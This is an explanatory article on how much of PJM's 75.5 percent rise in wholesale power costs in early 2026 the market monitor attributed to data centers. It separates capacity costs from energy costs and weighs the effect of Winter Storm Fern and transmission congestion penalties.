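# How much of PJM's early-2026 wholesale power price rise the market monitor attributed to data centers

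## What are PJM, its market monitor and the cost that rose?

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage power grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia, along with the wholesale markets where power plants sell electricity to the companies that supply homes and businesses. In May 2026 Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that reviews those markets, reported that wholesale power had cost 75.5 percent more in January to March than a year earlier. Data centers are the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence and most other online services. The monitor's dollar estimates of what they added cover only capacity, a payment that power plants receive for being available. Capacity made up about a quarter of the rise, though many headlines attributed the whole rise to data centers.

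PJM dates from 1927 and serves 67 million people, according to its July auction results (PJM, 2026). It directs the flow of power over more than 88,000 miles of transmission line, plans new lines and runs the wholesale power markets. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees interstate wholesale power, must approve PJM's rules. States control retail rates and where power plants may go.

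A megawatt (MW) is a unit for the rate at which electricity is supplied or used at a given moment, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount that one megawatt delivers in an hour. A typical American household uses a little under one megawatt-hour a month.

### The monitor

FERC requires a market like PJM's to have a monitor. PJM's monitor is Monitoring Analytics, a company headed by Joseph Bowring that dates from August 2008. Its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), a set of slides for PJM's members, describes the company as independent of PJM's management, its board and the firms that trade in its markets. The company answers to FERC and to PJM's markets, and to the PJM Board only for the administration of its contract.

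The monitor checks the prices that power plant owners ask for, looks for signs of market manipulation, and recommends rule changes. It cannot punish violations, so it refers those it finds to FERC, which has enforcement powers. The monitor also publishes a long annual report on how competitive each market was. Its quarterly reports, including the one from May 2026, update parts of the annual report and cover topics it thinks need attention.

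The monitor is independent of PJM, but it both measures the data center effect and argues for a particular remedy. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) recommends that large data centers bring their own new power plants, and judges the results of the last three capacity auctions it covers "not competitive". PJM (2026) told its members in April that only Monitoring Analytics now calculates and publishes the total wholesale cost.

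### The total cost of wholesale power

The figure that rose by 75.5 percent is what the monitor calls the total cost of wholesale power. The monitor calculates it by adding up the charges for energy, capacity, transmission, ancillary services and administration, then dividing by the electricity that customers drew from the grid over the same period. In 2025 the charges came to $67.0 billion and customers drew about 811 million megawatt-hours, so the total cost was $82.67 per megawatt-hour, or a little over 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

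| Component | What it pays for | 2025 cost per MWh | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The electricity itself | $49.28 | 59.6% |
| Transmission | Using and expanding the high-voltage lines | $18.53 | 22.4% |
| Capacity | Commitments to be available when the grid needs power | $13.09 | 15.8% |
| Ancillary services | Reserves, fine balancing, voltage support, restarting after a blackout | $1.10 | 1.3% |
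| Administration | Fees for PJM and for reliability bodies | $0.67 | 0.8% |

The result is an average, and Monitoring Analytics warns against using it to calculate the cost of any particular market activity. For example, PJM charges suppliers for capacity according to their share of the capacity the system needs, not by the megawatt-hour, and the monitor divides those charges by all the electricity used.

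PJM's energy price, which is only part of the total cost, averaged $50.73 per megawatt-hour in 2025, about $32 less than the total. The energy component in the table differs slightly from this price because the monitor subtracts certain credits that customers receive and adds some extra payments to generators.

A household bill includes wholesale costs, but also the cost of local poles and wires, for which state regulators set the charges. The headline of Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), a Bloomberg story, refers to a power bill, but the figures beneath it are the monitor's wholesale cost per megawatt-hour. Retail contracts can delay and soften the effect of wholesale prices on bills. In New Jersey, customers who have not chosen a supplier get power that their utility buys through a yearly auction, from companies that commit for three years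 at a time. Average bills in the state rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the state's utility regulator. The total cost of wholesale power across PJM rose by 48.9 percent that year. The comparison is loose because one figure covers a state and the other the whole region, but it gives some idea of how much the two measures can differ.

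### How PJM sets the energy price

Generators offer their output to PJM at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The last plant needed, called the marginal unit, sets the price that every plant running at that place and time receives.

To illustrate this with hypothetical numbers, suppose one plant offers 60 MW at $20 per MWh, another 50 MW at $45 and a third 50 MW at $200. If customers need 100 MW, the $45 plant is marginal and an hour of power costs $4,500. If they need 115 MW, PJM also needs the $200 plant, and the hour costs $23,000. A 15 percent increase in load makes the total cost about five times as high. Higher fuel prices can also raise the price paid to every plant. When gas gets more expensive and a gas plant is marginal, a nuclear plant earns more too, even though its own costs haven't changed.

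The price also varies by location, which is why it is formally called the locational marginal price, or LMP. When a transmission line is full, cheap power on one side cannot reach customers on the other, and PJM has to run a more expensive plant closer to them.

All this makes the price volatile. Monitoring Analytics lists yearly averages of $21.77 in 2020, $80.14 in 2022 and $31.08 in 2023.

### Why customers pay separately for capacity

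A grid needs some plants that run for only a few very hot or very cold hours a year. Their energy sales in those hours may not cover the cost of keeping them open, let alone of building new ones. Economists call this the "missing money" problem. PJM addresses it with capacity payments, which owners receive for committing to be available, even if PJM rarely calls on their plants.

From 1974 to 1999, as Lahvis and colleagues recount, each utility in PJM had to show two years ahead that it would have enough capacity for its own customers plus a reserve. Then states began to let customers choose among competing suppliers. Many of those suppliers owned no plants and needed somewhere to buy capacity, so PJM opened a daily capacity market in 1999. Suppliers bought less than 10 percent of the capacity they needed there, and prices were near zero, too low to justify building anything. In 2007 PJM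 replaced it with the present system, in which it buys most of the capacity for a whole delivery year in a main auction, normally three years in advance, and makes adjustments in smaller auctions later. The long lead is meant to give investors time to respond to the price.

### Inside a capacity auction

PJM begins with a forecast of peak load, the most electricity that customers will draw at once during the delivery year. Its models use past metered load, weather, economic growth and trends in equipment such as electric cars. Utilities then report large additions that the models would miss, and most of the forecast data center load comes from these reports. PJM forecast a peak of 153,883 MW for the 2025/2026 delivery year, up from 150,640 MW for the year before.

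PJM adds a reserve margin to the forecast peak. It simulates thousands of combinations of weather, load and plant breakdowns to find the margin at which it would expect to run short on no more than one day in ten years. For 2025/2026, that margin was 17.8 percent. The forecast and the margin together determine the reliability requirement, which is the amount of capacity PJM aims to secure.

The 146,570 MW that PJM secured for 2025/2026 is less than the forecast peak because PJM counts capacity in "unforced" megawatts. It credits each plant only with what it expects the plant to deliver in the riskiest hours, so a plant able to produce 100 MW on a good day might count for 80.

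PJM limits what it will pay to meet the requirement by using a demand curve, an administratively set line that gives the price for each quantity. In the version that Lahvis and colleagues draw, PJM pays the maximum price if it can get only 99 percent of the requirement or less, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and nothing at 106 percent. The maximum depends on the estimated cost of building a new power plant. The line is steep enough that, on a requirement of around 150,000 MW, the price falls from the maximum to half of it over less than 4,000 MW.

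Power plant owners then submit offers, as do companies that pay customers to cut their electricity use at critical times. PJM caps offers from existing plants when a few owners are large enough to push up the price. It ranks the offers from lowest to highest, and the clearing price is where they meet the demand curve. Every seller whose offer clears receives that price, including owners who would have kept their plants open for much less. A higher demand forecast therefore raises the cost of all the capacity bought in the auction, not just the extra megawatts the forecast added.

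If there are too few offers to reach the sloping part of the curve, the price is the maximum. Since the 2026/2027 auction, that maximum has been a negotiated cap, which also lowers the monitor's estimates of the data center effect.

### The clearing prices

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the recent results for the grid as a whole:

| Delivery year | Clearing price per MW-day | Capacity cleared (MW) | Value at clearing prices |
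|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | 147,479 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | 135,684 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | 134,205 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | 134,478 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | 138,318 | $16.4 billion |

In 2025/2026, the Baltimore Gas and Electric zone in Maryland cleared at $466.35 and the Dominion zone in Virginia and North Carolina at $444.26, both above the $269.92 price that applied elsewhere. PJM's results announcement, *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region* (2024), attributed the higher prices to too few plants inside the two zones and too little transmission to bring in capacity from outside. If every zone had cleared at $269.92, the year's capacity would have cost about $13.4 billion instead of the $14.7 billion in the table. Some zones also paid more than $28.92 in 2024/2025. Each of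 the three auctions since 2025/2026 has set a single price for the whole grid.

The ninefold jump between the first two rows comes with two cautions. It started from a very low price, $28.92, the lowest in a run that began at $164.77 for 2018/2019. PJM also changed how it converts a plant's full output into unforced megawatts at the same time, so a megawatt in the second row is not quite the same product as one in the first. The monitor's cost per megawatt-hour avoids the second problem because it counts dollars. On that measure, capacity cost $13.95 in 2018, fell to $3.61 in 2024 and rose back to $13.09 in 2025.

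The values in the last column overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts with them. PJM notes that the load they serve this way is not exposed to the auction price.

### Whose price applies when

A delivery year runs from June 1 to May 31. January to March 2026 therefore fell in 2025/2026, when customers were paying prices set in the July 2024 auction. January to March 2025 fell in 2024/2025, when the price was $28.92. The largest jump in the table came between these two quarters.

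The cost of capacity rose from $4.16 per megawatt-hour in May 2025 to $18.12 in June, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) for April.

Because the capacity price was set in July 2024, the only data centers that could have contributed to the rise in capacity costs are those in PJM's 2024 load forecast, whether already running or still expected.

PJM held the July 2024 auction less than a year before its delivery year, instead of the usual three years. It had planned the auction for May 2022, but auctions stopped while FERC considered new rules, and PJM has since been catching up on a compressed schedule. It planned to hold the next auction, for 2029/2030, in December 2026. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, reported in November that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates objected to the December date.

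### From megawatt-days to megawatt-hours

Auction prices are in dollars per megawatt-day, while the monitor reports costs in dollars per megawatt-hour. Dividing the auction price of $269.92 by 24 hours gives $11.25 per megawatt-hour, but this understates the cost because PJM has to secure enough capacity for peak demand plus a reserve, and customers use much less than that in an average hour.

A better calculation starts from the 146,570 MW that PJM secured for 2025/2026. This includes 10,886 MW for utilities that meet their obligations outside the auction, and the calculation treats them as if they paid the auction rate.

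- Cost per day: 146,570 MW × $269.92 = about $39.6 million
- Load per day, January to March 2026: 213.2 million MWh ÷ 90 days = about 2.37 million MWh
- Cost per megawatt-hour: $39.6 million ÷ 2.37 million = about $16.70

The monitor's figure for the quarter was $17.78. It is above $16.70 mainly because it includes the higher prices in the Baltimore and Dominion zones, which the calculation leaves out.

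Because the daily charge for capacity is roughly fixed, its cost per megawatt-hour falls in months when people use more electricity. Under the same auction price, capacity cost $15.90 per megawatt-hour in the cold January of 2026 and $21.21 in March, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) for July. When the $329.17 price took effect in June 2026, higher electricity use brought the cost per megawatt-hour down from $22.13 to $20.33, even though the daily charge rose by about 8 percent.

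## What did the May 2026 report find, and which costs rose?

Energy accounted for 73 percent of the rise in the total cost of wholesale power between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and capacity for 24 percent. The monitor's strongest statements about data centers concern capacity. News stories often printed those statements beside the 75.5 percent figure, which made the two look like a single finding.

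### The verdicts on the two markets

Bowring announced the quarterly report on May 14, 2026, in a press release titled *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). The title refers to the energy market, but Bowring found that the results of the capacity auctions for 2025/2026, 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 "were not competitive, primarily as a result of forecast demand for data centers".

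The release does not mention data centers anywhere else. Its paragraph on the 75.5 percent rise divides the increase among the components without giving a cause. Only one of the three auctions Bowring named, the one for 2025/2026, affected what customers paid from January to March.

In its annual report for 2025, Monitoring Analytics grades each market's structure (whether a few owners could dictate the price), its participants' behavior and its results, and grades the rules separately. It calls the energy market's results competitive when the plants that set the price offer their power, on average, at or close to their marginal cost, the extra cost of producing one more megawatt-hour. Energy prices can therefore rise by two-thirds and the results still count as competitive, if fuel became more expensive or PJM had to call on plants that cost more to run. The monitor judged the energy market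 competitive on this basis in the first quarter of 2026, but noted that high markups at some plants did affect prices.

In its annual report, the monitor gave the capacity market failing grades for structure, behavior and results. The failure on structure long predates the data center boom. The monitor tests whether PJM could still get enough capacity without the plants of three suppliers taken together, and the market has failed that test in almost every auction since 2007. The monitor based the grade for results on the 2026/2027 auction and gave two reasons for it. One is PJM's method of converting a plant's full output into unforced megawatts, which the monitor thinks misjudges what gas, coal and other thermal plants contribute in winter. The other is the failure to deal with large data center loads.

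Bowring's "primarily" ranks data centers above the other reason. It is also a little stronger than "in significant part", the phrase used when the annual report came out in March, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. For the report on the first half of 2026, Bowring blamed "the inclusion of forecast demand for data centers", according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. There he puts more of the blame on a choice in PJM's rules, since PJM could in principle run an auction without the data center forecast.

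PJM spokesperson Jeff Shields said that the higher prices accurately reflected tightening supply and demand, and that "the markets are functioning correctly" (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*).

### What the monitor wrote about data centers

The full report is 937 pages long and more forceful than the release. In its central sentence, the monitor calls data center load growth "the primary reason for recent and expected capacity market conditions" (quoted in full in Vigliarolo (2026), *Datacenters slurping up so much juice they boosted prices 75%*). The monitor lists those conditions as the growth in PJM's total load forecast, the tight balance between supply and demand, and high prices.

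The monitor also says that without data center growth, "both actual and forecast", the capacity market would not have had such a tight balance or "the same high prices". De Chant (2026) also quotes the latter phrase in *Power prices are up 76% on America's biggest grid*. Elsewhere, the monitor describes current conditions in the capacity market as "almost entirely" the result of large data center loads, according to TheEnergyMag's *PJM's $23B Warning* (2026).

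These strong claims are all about the capacity market, and even there they don't rule out other causes besides data centers. In July, Monitoring Analytics told PJM's members that data center load accounted for some, but not all, of the increase in capacity market costs.

The most widely quoted sentence, "The price impacts on customers have been very large and are not reversible," is easier to misread. Marshall, De Chant and Vigliarolo all quote it in stories that lead with the 75.5 percent rise or the new price of $136.53, where "price impacts" sounds like the whole rise in wholesale costs. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026) states outright that the monitor found data centers had "directly caused" the 75.5 percent rise.

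The March annual report has an almost identical sentence, and the context there shows that the price impacts are those of the capacity auctions. Monitoring Analytics describes just before it how far the auctions for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 fell short of the capacity PJM needed, and warns just after it about the next capacity auction. "Not reversible" also makes sense for capacity prices, because the auctions have already fixed them through May 2028, but it would be an odd description of the energy price, which can fall within hours.

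The monitor does expect data centers to affect the other components. Gizmodo's *Power Prices in Eastern U.S. Spike 76% Thanks to AI Data Centers* quotes it describing "a significant and irreversible impact on PJM customers", which they will pay for through May 31, 2028. The monitor then predicts further effects from higher transmission costs, energy prices and capacity prices. May 31, 2028 is the last day of a delivery year, so the impact that has already happened is on capacity. The monitor mentions energy and transmission only in its prediction and gives no amount for either. It does not say in this passage whether data centers had already raised energy prices by early 2026.

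### The rise by component

Monitoring Analytics had published the cost figures in slides for PJM's members on April 22, three weeks before the release. All amounts in the table are in dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Component | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Rise | Component's own growth | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $54.67 | $97.56 | $42.90 | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| Capacity | $3.57 | $17.78 | $14.21 | 398.1% | 24.2% |
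| Transmission | $17.86 | $18.80 | $0.94 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Ancillary services | $1.02 | $1.73 | $0.71 | 69.0% | 1.2% |
| Administration | $0.66 | $0.66 | $0.00 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Total | $77.78 | $136.53 | $58.75 | 75.5% | 100% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse, and the release's wording makes it easier. The release gives each component's growth from a year earlier as 78.5 percent for energy, 398.1 percent for capacity and 5.3 percent for transmission. But the sentence begins "Of the $58.75 increase", so the figures read like shares of the increase. They can't be shares, because they add up to 482 percent. The preceding paragraph adds to the confusion because it has a sentence about the energy price that begins the same way, and the percentages there are shares. Energy's growth rate is also close to its share of the increase, so someone who checks only that number may miss the mistake.

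A component's share of the rise depends on how large it was to begin with as well as on how fast it grew:

share of the rise = share of the starting cost × own growth ÷ growth of the total

Energy costs made up 70.3 percent of the total in early 2025 and rose 78.5 percent, while the total rose 75.5 percent. Energy therefore accounted for about 73 percent of the rise (70.3 × 78.5 ÷ 75.5). Capacity costs made up 4.6 percent of the total and rose 398.1 percent, which accounted for about 24 percent of the rise (4.6 × 398.1 ÷ 75.5). Capacity costs grew about five times as fast as energy costs but started about one-fifteenth as large.

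The growth rate of capacity costs does not by itself show how much they added to the total cost. Capacity costs grew by 262.3 percent between 2024 and 2025, much less than the 398.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Yet they accounted for $9.48 of the $27.15 rise in the total cost in 2025, or 35 percent, because energy prices rose by less.

If only capacity costs had changed, the total would have risen 18.3 percent, from $77.78 to $91.99. Anything that acted through capacity costs alone could not have added more than that. If only energy costs had changed, the total would have risen 55.2 percent.

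Marshall's article contrasts the 398 percent rise in capacity costs with a rise of roughly 5 percent in transmission costs, but omits energy, the largest component. TheEnergyMag correctly reports that energy costs rose most in dollars and capacity costs rose most in percentage terms.

### Inside the components

The release also reports that the energy price rose by 67.8 percent, from $52.20 to $87.57 per megawatt-hour. This is the real-time price, which PJM calculates every five minutes as power flows. It is a different measure from the energy component, which rose by 78.5 percent to $97.56. Suppliers buy most of their electricity in a separate market the day before. In the first quarter of 2026, their purchases there equaled 98.5 percent of the load that customers actually drew. Dividing the monitor's day-ahead charges by those purchases gives an average of about $96.50 per megawatt-hour,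 well above the real-time price.

Day-ahead purchases account for $42.06 of the $42.90 increase in energy costs. Generators whose sales did not cover their costs received extra payments, which rose from $2.27 to $4.61 per megawatt-hour, but larger credits to customers more than offset the increase. Fuel costs contributed most to the rise in the real-time price, followed by penalties that PJM's software adds when transmission lines are overloaded.

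The monitor's $14.21 increase in capacity costs includes the change in payments to plants that PJM keeps open past their planned retirement because the local grid needs them. That item went from a charge of $0.13 to a credit of $0.56. Without it, capacity costs rose slightly more, by $14.90, from $3.44 to $18.34.

Capacity overtook transmission as the second-largest component in June 2025, when the new capacity price took effect, and stayed ahead every month through December. Monitoring Analytics notes that capacity had not been larger since transmission passed it in 2019. Transmission was slightly larger again in the first quarter of 2026, at $18.80 compared with $17.78 for capacity.

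Transmission contributed little to the rise. Charges for using the existing network rose 7.5 percent, while the charge that recovers the cost of new projects fell from $2.66 to $2.48 per megawatt-hour. The monitor expects data centers to make transmission much more expensive, but that effect was not yet visible in these charges.

Nearly all the increase in ancillary services came from regulation, the moment-to-moment adjustment that keeps supply matched to load. Its cost more than tripled, from $0.32 to $1.02. PJM introduced a new regulation market design on October 1, 2025, and the monthly cost rose from $0.29 in September to $1.01 in October. The timing suggests that the new rules contributed more to the increase than any change in load did. In April the monitor told PJM's members that it was still working with PJM on problems in how the new market sets prices.

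Customers also used 3.1 percent more electricity than a year earlier, so their total costs grew faster than the cost per megawatt-hour. Total costs rose 80.9 percent, from $16.1 billion to $29.1 billion. Energy accounted for about $9.5 billion of the $13.0 billion increase and capacity for $3.1 billion.

### Three very different months

The quarterly average hides a large change between January and March. The April slides from Monitoring Analytics give the cost of each month, again in dollars per megawatt-hour:

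| Month | Total in 2025 | Total in 2026 | Rise | Rise in energy | Rise in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $92.97 | $192.63 | $99.66 | $85.11 (85%) | $12.57 (13%) |
| February | $70.82 | $120.17 | $49.35 | $34.29 (69%) | $13.51 (27%) |
| March | $65.84 | $84.85 | $19.01 | $0.73 (4%) | $16.98 (89%) |

The percentages in brackets are shares of that month's rise. Transmission, ancillary services and administration together added between $1 and $2 each month.

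In January the total cost more than doubled from a year earlier, almost entirely because of energy. In March it rose 29 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for the first quarter as a whole. Energy cost about the same that month as it had a year earlier, and capacity made up nearly all of the increase. Looking only at March would therefore overstate capacity's share of the quarter's rise.

Multiplying each month's costs by its load gives the amounts in dollars. Capacity added about $1.0 billion in January, $0.9 billion in February and $1.1 billion in March. Energy added $6.8 billion in January, $2.5 billion in February and $0.1 billion in March. January's energy increase alone was more than half of the $13.0 billion increase for the quarter.

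This affects how long the higher costs are likely to last. The daily capacity charge stays roughly the same until the delivery year ends. The increase in energy costs had almost disappeared before the monitor released its report in May. It partly returned that month, when energy cost $45.27 per megawatt-hour, compared with $34.35 in May 2025. Even so, none of the following three months came close to January.

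The monitor revises its monthly figures as PJM settles its accounts. In February, Monitoring Analytics (2026) put January's total at $193.49 per megawatt-hour. The figure fell to $192.63 by April and $191.00 by July, mostly because of larger credits to customers for grid congestion. The July slides also lower February's total to $119.79 and raise March's to $85.14. Weighting the revised monthly totals by load gives a quarterly total of about $135.89 per megawatt-hour, a rise of 74.7 percent. The revisions barely change how the rise divides between energy and capacity.

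### How the choice of comparison affects the result

Capacity looks important in the first quarter partly because the comparison is with early 2025, before the new capacity price took effect. Weighting the monthly figures by load gives an average total cost of $92.14 per megawatt-hour for the last three months of 2025. Between that quarter and the first quarter of 2026, energy rose from $50.34 to $97.56, while capacity fell from $20.56 to $17.78 as customers used more electricity in the winter. On this comparison, energy costs rose by more than the total cost did.

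The usual comparison is with the same quarter a year earlier, which is sensible because autumn and winter differ in weather and demand. It also includes the increase in capacity costs, which customers were still paying. But that increase appears in every month's comparison from June 2025 through May 2026, even though the capacity price changed only once.

The effect is visible in the monitor's later figures. For the first half of 2026, the total cost was 50.3 percent higher than a year earlier. Capacity accounted for about 34 percent of the rise, up from 24 percent in the first quarter, because January's energy costs carried less weight. In June 2026, the first month for which both years included a high capacity price, the total was $89.19 per megawatt-hour, less than 2 percent higher than the $87.68 in June 2025.

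## Why did energy prices rise, and did data centers contribute?

Energy prices rose mainly because of Winter Storm Fern, a long cold spell in late January and early February that made gas very expensive and overloaded PJM's transmission lines. Data centers probably made the rise larger because they added to demand when the grid had little spare capacity. The size of their effect is unknown because the monitor does not separate data centers from other customers when it breaks down the energy price.

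The price in question is the real-time LMP, which rose by $35.37 per megawatt-hour, from $52.20 to $87.57.

### How the monitor splits the price

For each five-minute interval, the monitor splits the marginal plants' offers into costs such as fuel, emissions permits and maintenance, plus any markup. When full transmission lines make several plants marginal at once, it weights each plant by its influence on the price at each location. It then averages the results over the quarter, weighted by load.

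Suppose a gas plant sets the price at $40 per megawatt-hour and burns 8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas to produce each megawatt-hour. If gas costs $4 per MMBtu, fuel makes up $32 of the price, and permits, maintenance and markup make up the other $8. If gas rises to $10, fuel makes up $80 and the price rises to $88. The monitor would record the whole $48 increase under fuel.

In its May release, Monitoring Analytics split the quarter's rise as follows:

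| Component | What it covers | Rise per MWh | Share of rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and consumables | Gas, coal, oil and other supplies that marginal plants use up | $14.92 | 42.2% |
| Transmission constraint penalty factor | A preset amount that enters the price when PJM cannot keep a line within its limit | $9.73 | 27.5% |
| Market power | Markups over cost, and certain allowances in plants' offers | $3.56 | 10.1% |
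| Emissions | Permits and other costs of emission limits | $1.26 | 3.6% |
| Scarcity | Increases that apply when PJM runs short of reserves | $0.85 | 2.4% |
| Pre-emergency demand response | Payments that customers asked for to cut their use during Fern | $0.18 | 0.5% |
| Administrative cap | A limit of $3,700 per MWh on part of the price | −$0.03 | −0.1% |
| Not itemized | The remainder | $4.90 | 13.9% |

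The market power line is less alarming than it sounds. In the monitor's more detailed table for January to June, published in August, the market power figure matches the sum of markups above cost, markups below cost, maintenance, and a 10 percent allowance that PJM's rules let plants add to their costs. The allowance grows automatically when fuel gets more expensive. But markups above cost rose from $3.17 to $6.02 per megawatt-hour over those six months.

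The same table gives some idea of what the remainder contains. Among the items the May release leaves out, "market-to-market" costs rose the most, from $0.71 to $2.94 per megawatt-hour. These costs arise when PJM and a neighboring grid work together to relieve a crowded line.

Shortages contributed little to the price rise because they were brief. PJM's monthly reports list 22 five-minute intervals of shortage pricing in January, 38 in February and 21 in March, which total less than seven hours.

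### The penalty for overloaded lines

More than a quarter of the rise came from the penalty factor, a value that PJM's rules set in advance for overloading a power line. When a line is full and PJM has no suitable plant left to run on the far side of it, operators may let the flow exceed the limit. The software then values the overload at the penalty factor, which is $2,000 per megawatt-hour by default. This raises the price for everyone on the far side of the line, though nobody pays the penalty as a fine.

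In a hypothetical case, a city needs 1,050 MW. A power line can bring in up to 1,000 MW at $50 per megawatt-hour, and plants inside the city can supply up to 80 MW at $300. The line carries 1,000 MW, the local plants supply the other 50 MW, and the price in the city is $300.

Now suppose PJM enters a limit of 950 MW for the line. Even with the local plants at full output, the line has to carry 970 MW, which is 20 MW over the limit. The software treats this as an overload and adds the $2,000 penalty to the $50 price outside the city, so the city's price becomes $2,050. On a real grid, power spreads over many lines, so the effect is usually smaller. If only a quarter of each extra megawatt crossed the overloaded line, the penalty would add $500.

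PJM lowers limits in this way, typically by 5 percent. According to Monitoring Analytics, overloads on PJM's 500-kilovolt lines, which are among its largest, rose from 1,865 in the first half of 2025 to 8,920 in the first half of 2026, mostly during Fern (counting each overloaded line once per pricing interval). PJM was using a lowered limit in 95 percent of the 2026 cases. The monitor argues that PJM should not lower limits without much more analysis of what its lines can safely carry, and that most of the resulting penalties are wrong.

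If the monitor is right about this, PJM's operating practice caused part of the rise in energy prices. But a lowered limit only matters when flows are already close to the real limit, so heavy demand also contributed.

Another rule added to the price. Since 2021, PJM has let units that start quickly, mostly small gas turbines and diesel engines, set prices that include their start-up costs. The monitor estimates that this added about $1.38 billion to real-time costs in the first quarter of 2026, up from $0.67 billion a year earlier. Spread over each quarter's load, the increase accounts for roughly $3 of the $35.37 rise. This amount overlaps with the components in the table, so adding it to them would double-count.

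### What Winter Storm Fern did

Winter Storm Fern brought snow, sleet and ice to much of PJM's territory from January 23 to 26, and severe cold lasted for days afterward. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), the monitor's analysis of the event, covers the ten days from January 24 to February 2. Load averaged 125,573 MW over those days, 5.6 percent higher than in any other ten-day period in PJM's history.

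Load peaked at about 140,000 MW on January 29, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), below the winter record of almost 144,000 MW set on January 22, 2025. The comparison quarter, the first quarter of 2025, therefore also had a severe cold wave. Winter Storm Fern was unusual for how long demand stayed high.

The cold raised demand for gas in both homes and power plants while pipelines were restricting deliveries. PJM reported prices well over $100 per MMBtu at many trading points in the eastern US, and close to $300 in New York and New England. At a gas price of $100, a plant that burns 8 MMBtu per megawatt-hour would spend $800 on fuel for each megawatt-hour. Lost gas production was a smaller problem than in earlier storms. Appalachian gas output fell by about 5 percent, compared with 30 percent during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

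PJM put plant outages from January 23 to 31 at 24,273 MW, or about 13 percent of its generating capacity. Equipment problems were the main cause. Romero Luna found that they took out as much as 18,000 MW, while fuel-related outages reached about 1,600 MW, far below the 9,500 MW during Winter Storm Elliott.

Gas cost more than oil for most of the event, so plants that could burn either fuel had reason to switch to oil. Oil plants produced almost six times their 2025 average, and coal plants produced 74 percent more. Oil began to run low, so PJM asked the operators of about 90 oil-fired turbines to hold them back for emergencies. The US Department of Energy also allowed some plants to exceed the limits in their pollution permits. Over the whole quarter, oil generation rose 43.2 percent from a year earlier, while coal generation fell slightly.

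The real-time price averaged $290 per megawatt-hour over the ten days, and the day-ahead price averaged $362. On January 25, prices reached $400 to $700 in parts of the region but fell below zero in Illinois, where wind farms were producing more power than the lines could carry, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *'Real Questions About Winter Performance' as Cold Triggers Power Plant Outages* (2026). ACEG's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for more transmission, describes the same pattern of cheap power stuck on one side of a transmission bottleneck and price spikes on the other.

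A rough calculation shows how much those ten days affected the quarter:

- Load: 240 hours × 125,573 MW = about 30.1 million MWh, or 14 percent of the quarter's load
- Cost at the real-time price: 30.1 million × $290 = about $8.7 billion, or 47 percent of the quarter's total on that measure
- The other 80 days: $9.9 billion ÷ 183 million MWh = about $54 per MWh

Outside the storm, power cost about $2 more than the $52.20 average for the first quarter of 2025. That average includes the January 2025 cold wave, so comparing only ordinary days would show a larger increase. Still, most of the rise in the quarterly average came from the ten days of the storm.

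### Congestion and uplift

Congestion was one of two figures in the May release that rose even faster than the energy price. It is the difference between what customers pay for energy and what plants receive when lines are full. In the example of the city, customers would pay $2,050 for each megawatt-hour that came over the line, while the plants outside would receive $50. Total congestion rose 300 percent, from $503.3 million to $2.02 billion. Customers get some of this money back through credits, which returned 55.3 percent of congestion from June 2025 to March 2026.

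Uplift, PJM's name for extra payments to generators whose sales do not cover their costs, rose 108 percent, from $470.7 million to $979.8 million. Romero Luna counted $805 million during the ten days of Fern, more than four-fifths of the quarter's total.

Almost all of the uplift during the storm went to gas plants, and the way traders sell gas explains much of it. They mostly sell weekend gas in packages that cover several days, so PJM had to decide by the morning of Friday, January 23, which gas plants it wanted through Tuesday morning. It expected a record peak of about 147,000 MW on Tuesday. But temperatures were 6°F warmer than forecast, many schools and offices closed, and the peak was about 136,000 MW. PJM had already committed the plants, and uplift for that Tuesday alone was about $203 million.

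Data centers may have contributed to PJM's high forecast, but the immediate causes were the weather forecast, the closures and gas market rules.

### How much did load grow?

Average load rose 3.1 percent, from 95,801 MW to 98,749 MW. In its release, Monitoring Analytics did not divide this growth between weather, data centers and other customers. Load growth and price growth were only loosely connected in the monthly figures, which include July because it was the next month with very high prices.

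| Month | Growth in load | Real-time price, 2025 | Real-time price, 2026 | Growth in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.8% | $62.87 | $115.98 | 84% |
| February | 5.2% | $48.90 | $93.41 | 91% |
| March | 3.8% | $42.11 | $46.14 | 10% |
| July | −1.3% | $59.38 | $102.03 | 72% |

In January the price nearly doubled, though load was barely higher than in the cold January of 2025. In March load grew five times as fast as in January, but the price rose only about 10 percent. In July load fell, yet the price rose 72 percent. Growth in total load can't explain this pattern by itself. How close the grid was to its limits in the worst hours and the cost of fuel at the time seem to matter more.

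Weather explains some of the growth in load, but probably not all of it. PJM recorded two cold waves in January, and PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) from March describes February as much colder than usual. March was warmer than usual, according to PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) from April, yet load was 3.8 percent higher than in March 2025. New data centers would increase load even in a mild month, but so would new factories or electric heating.

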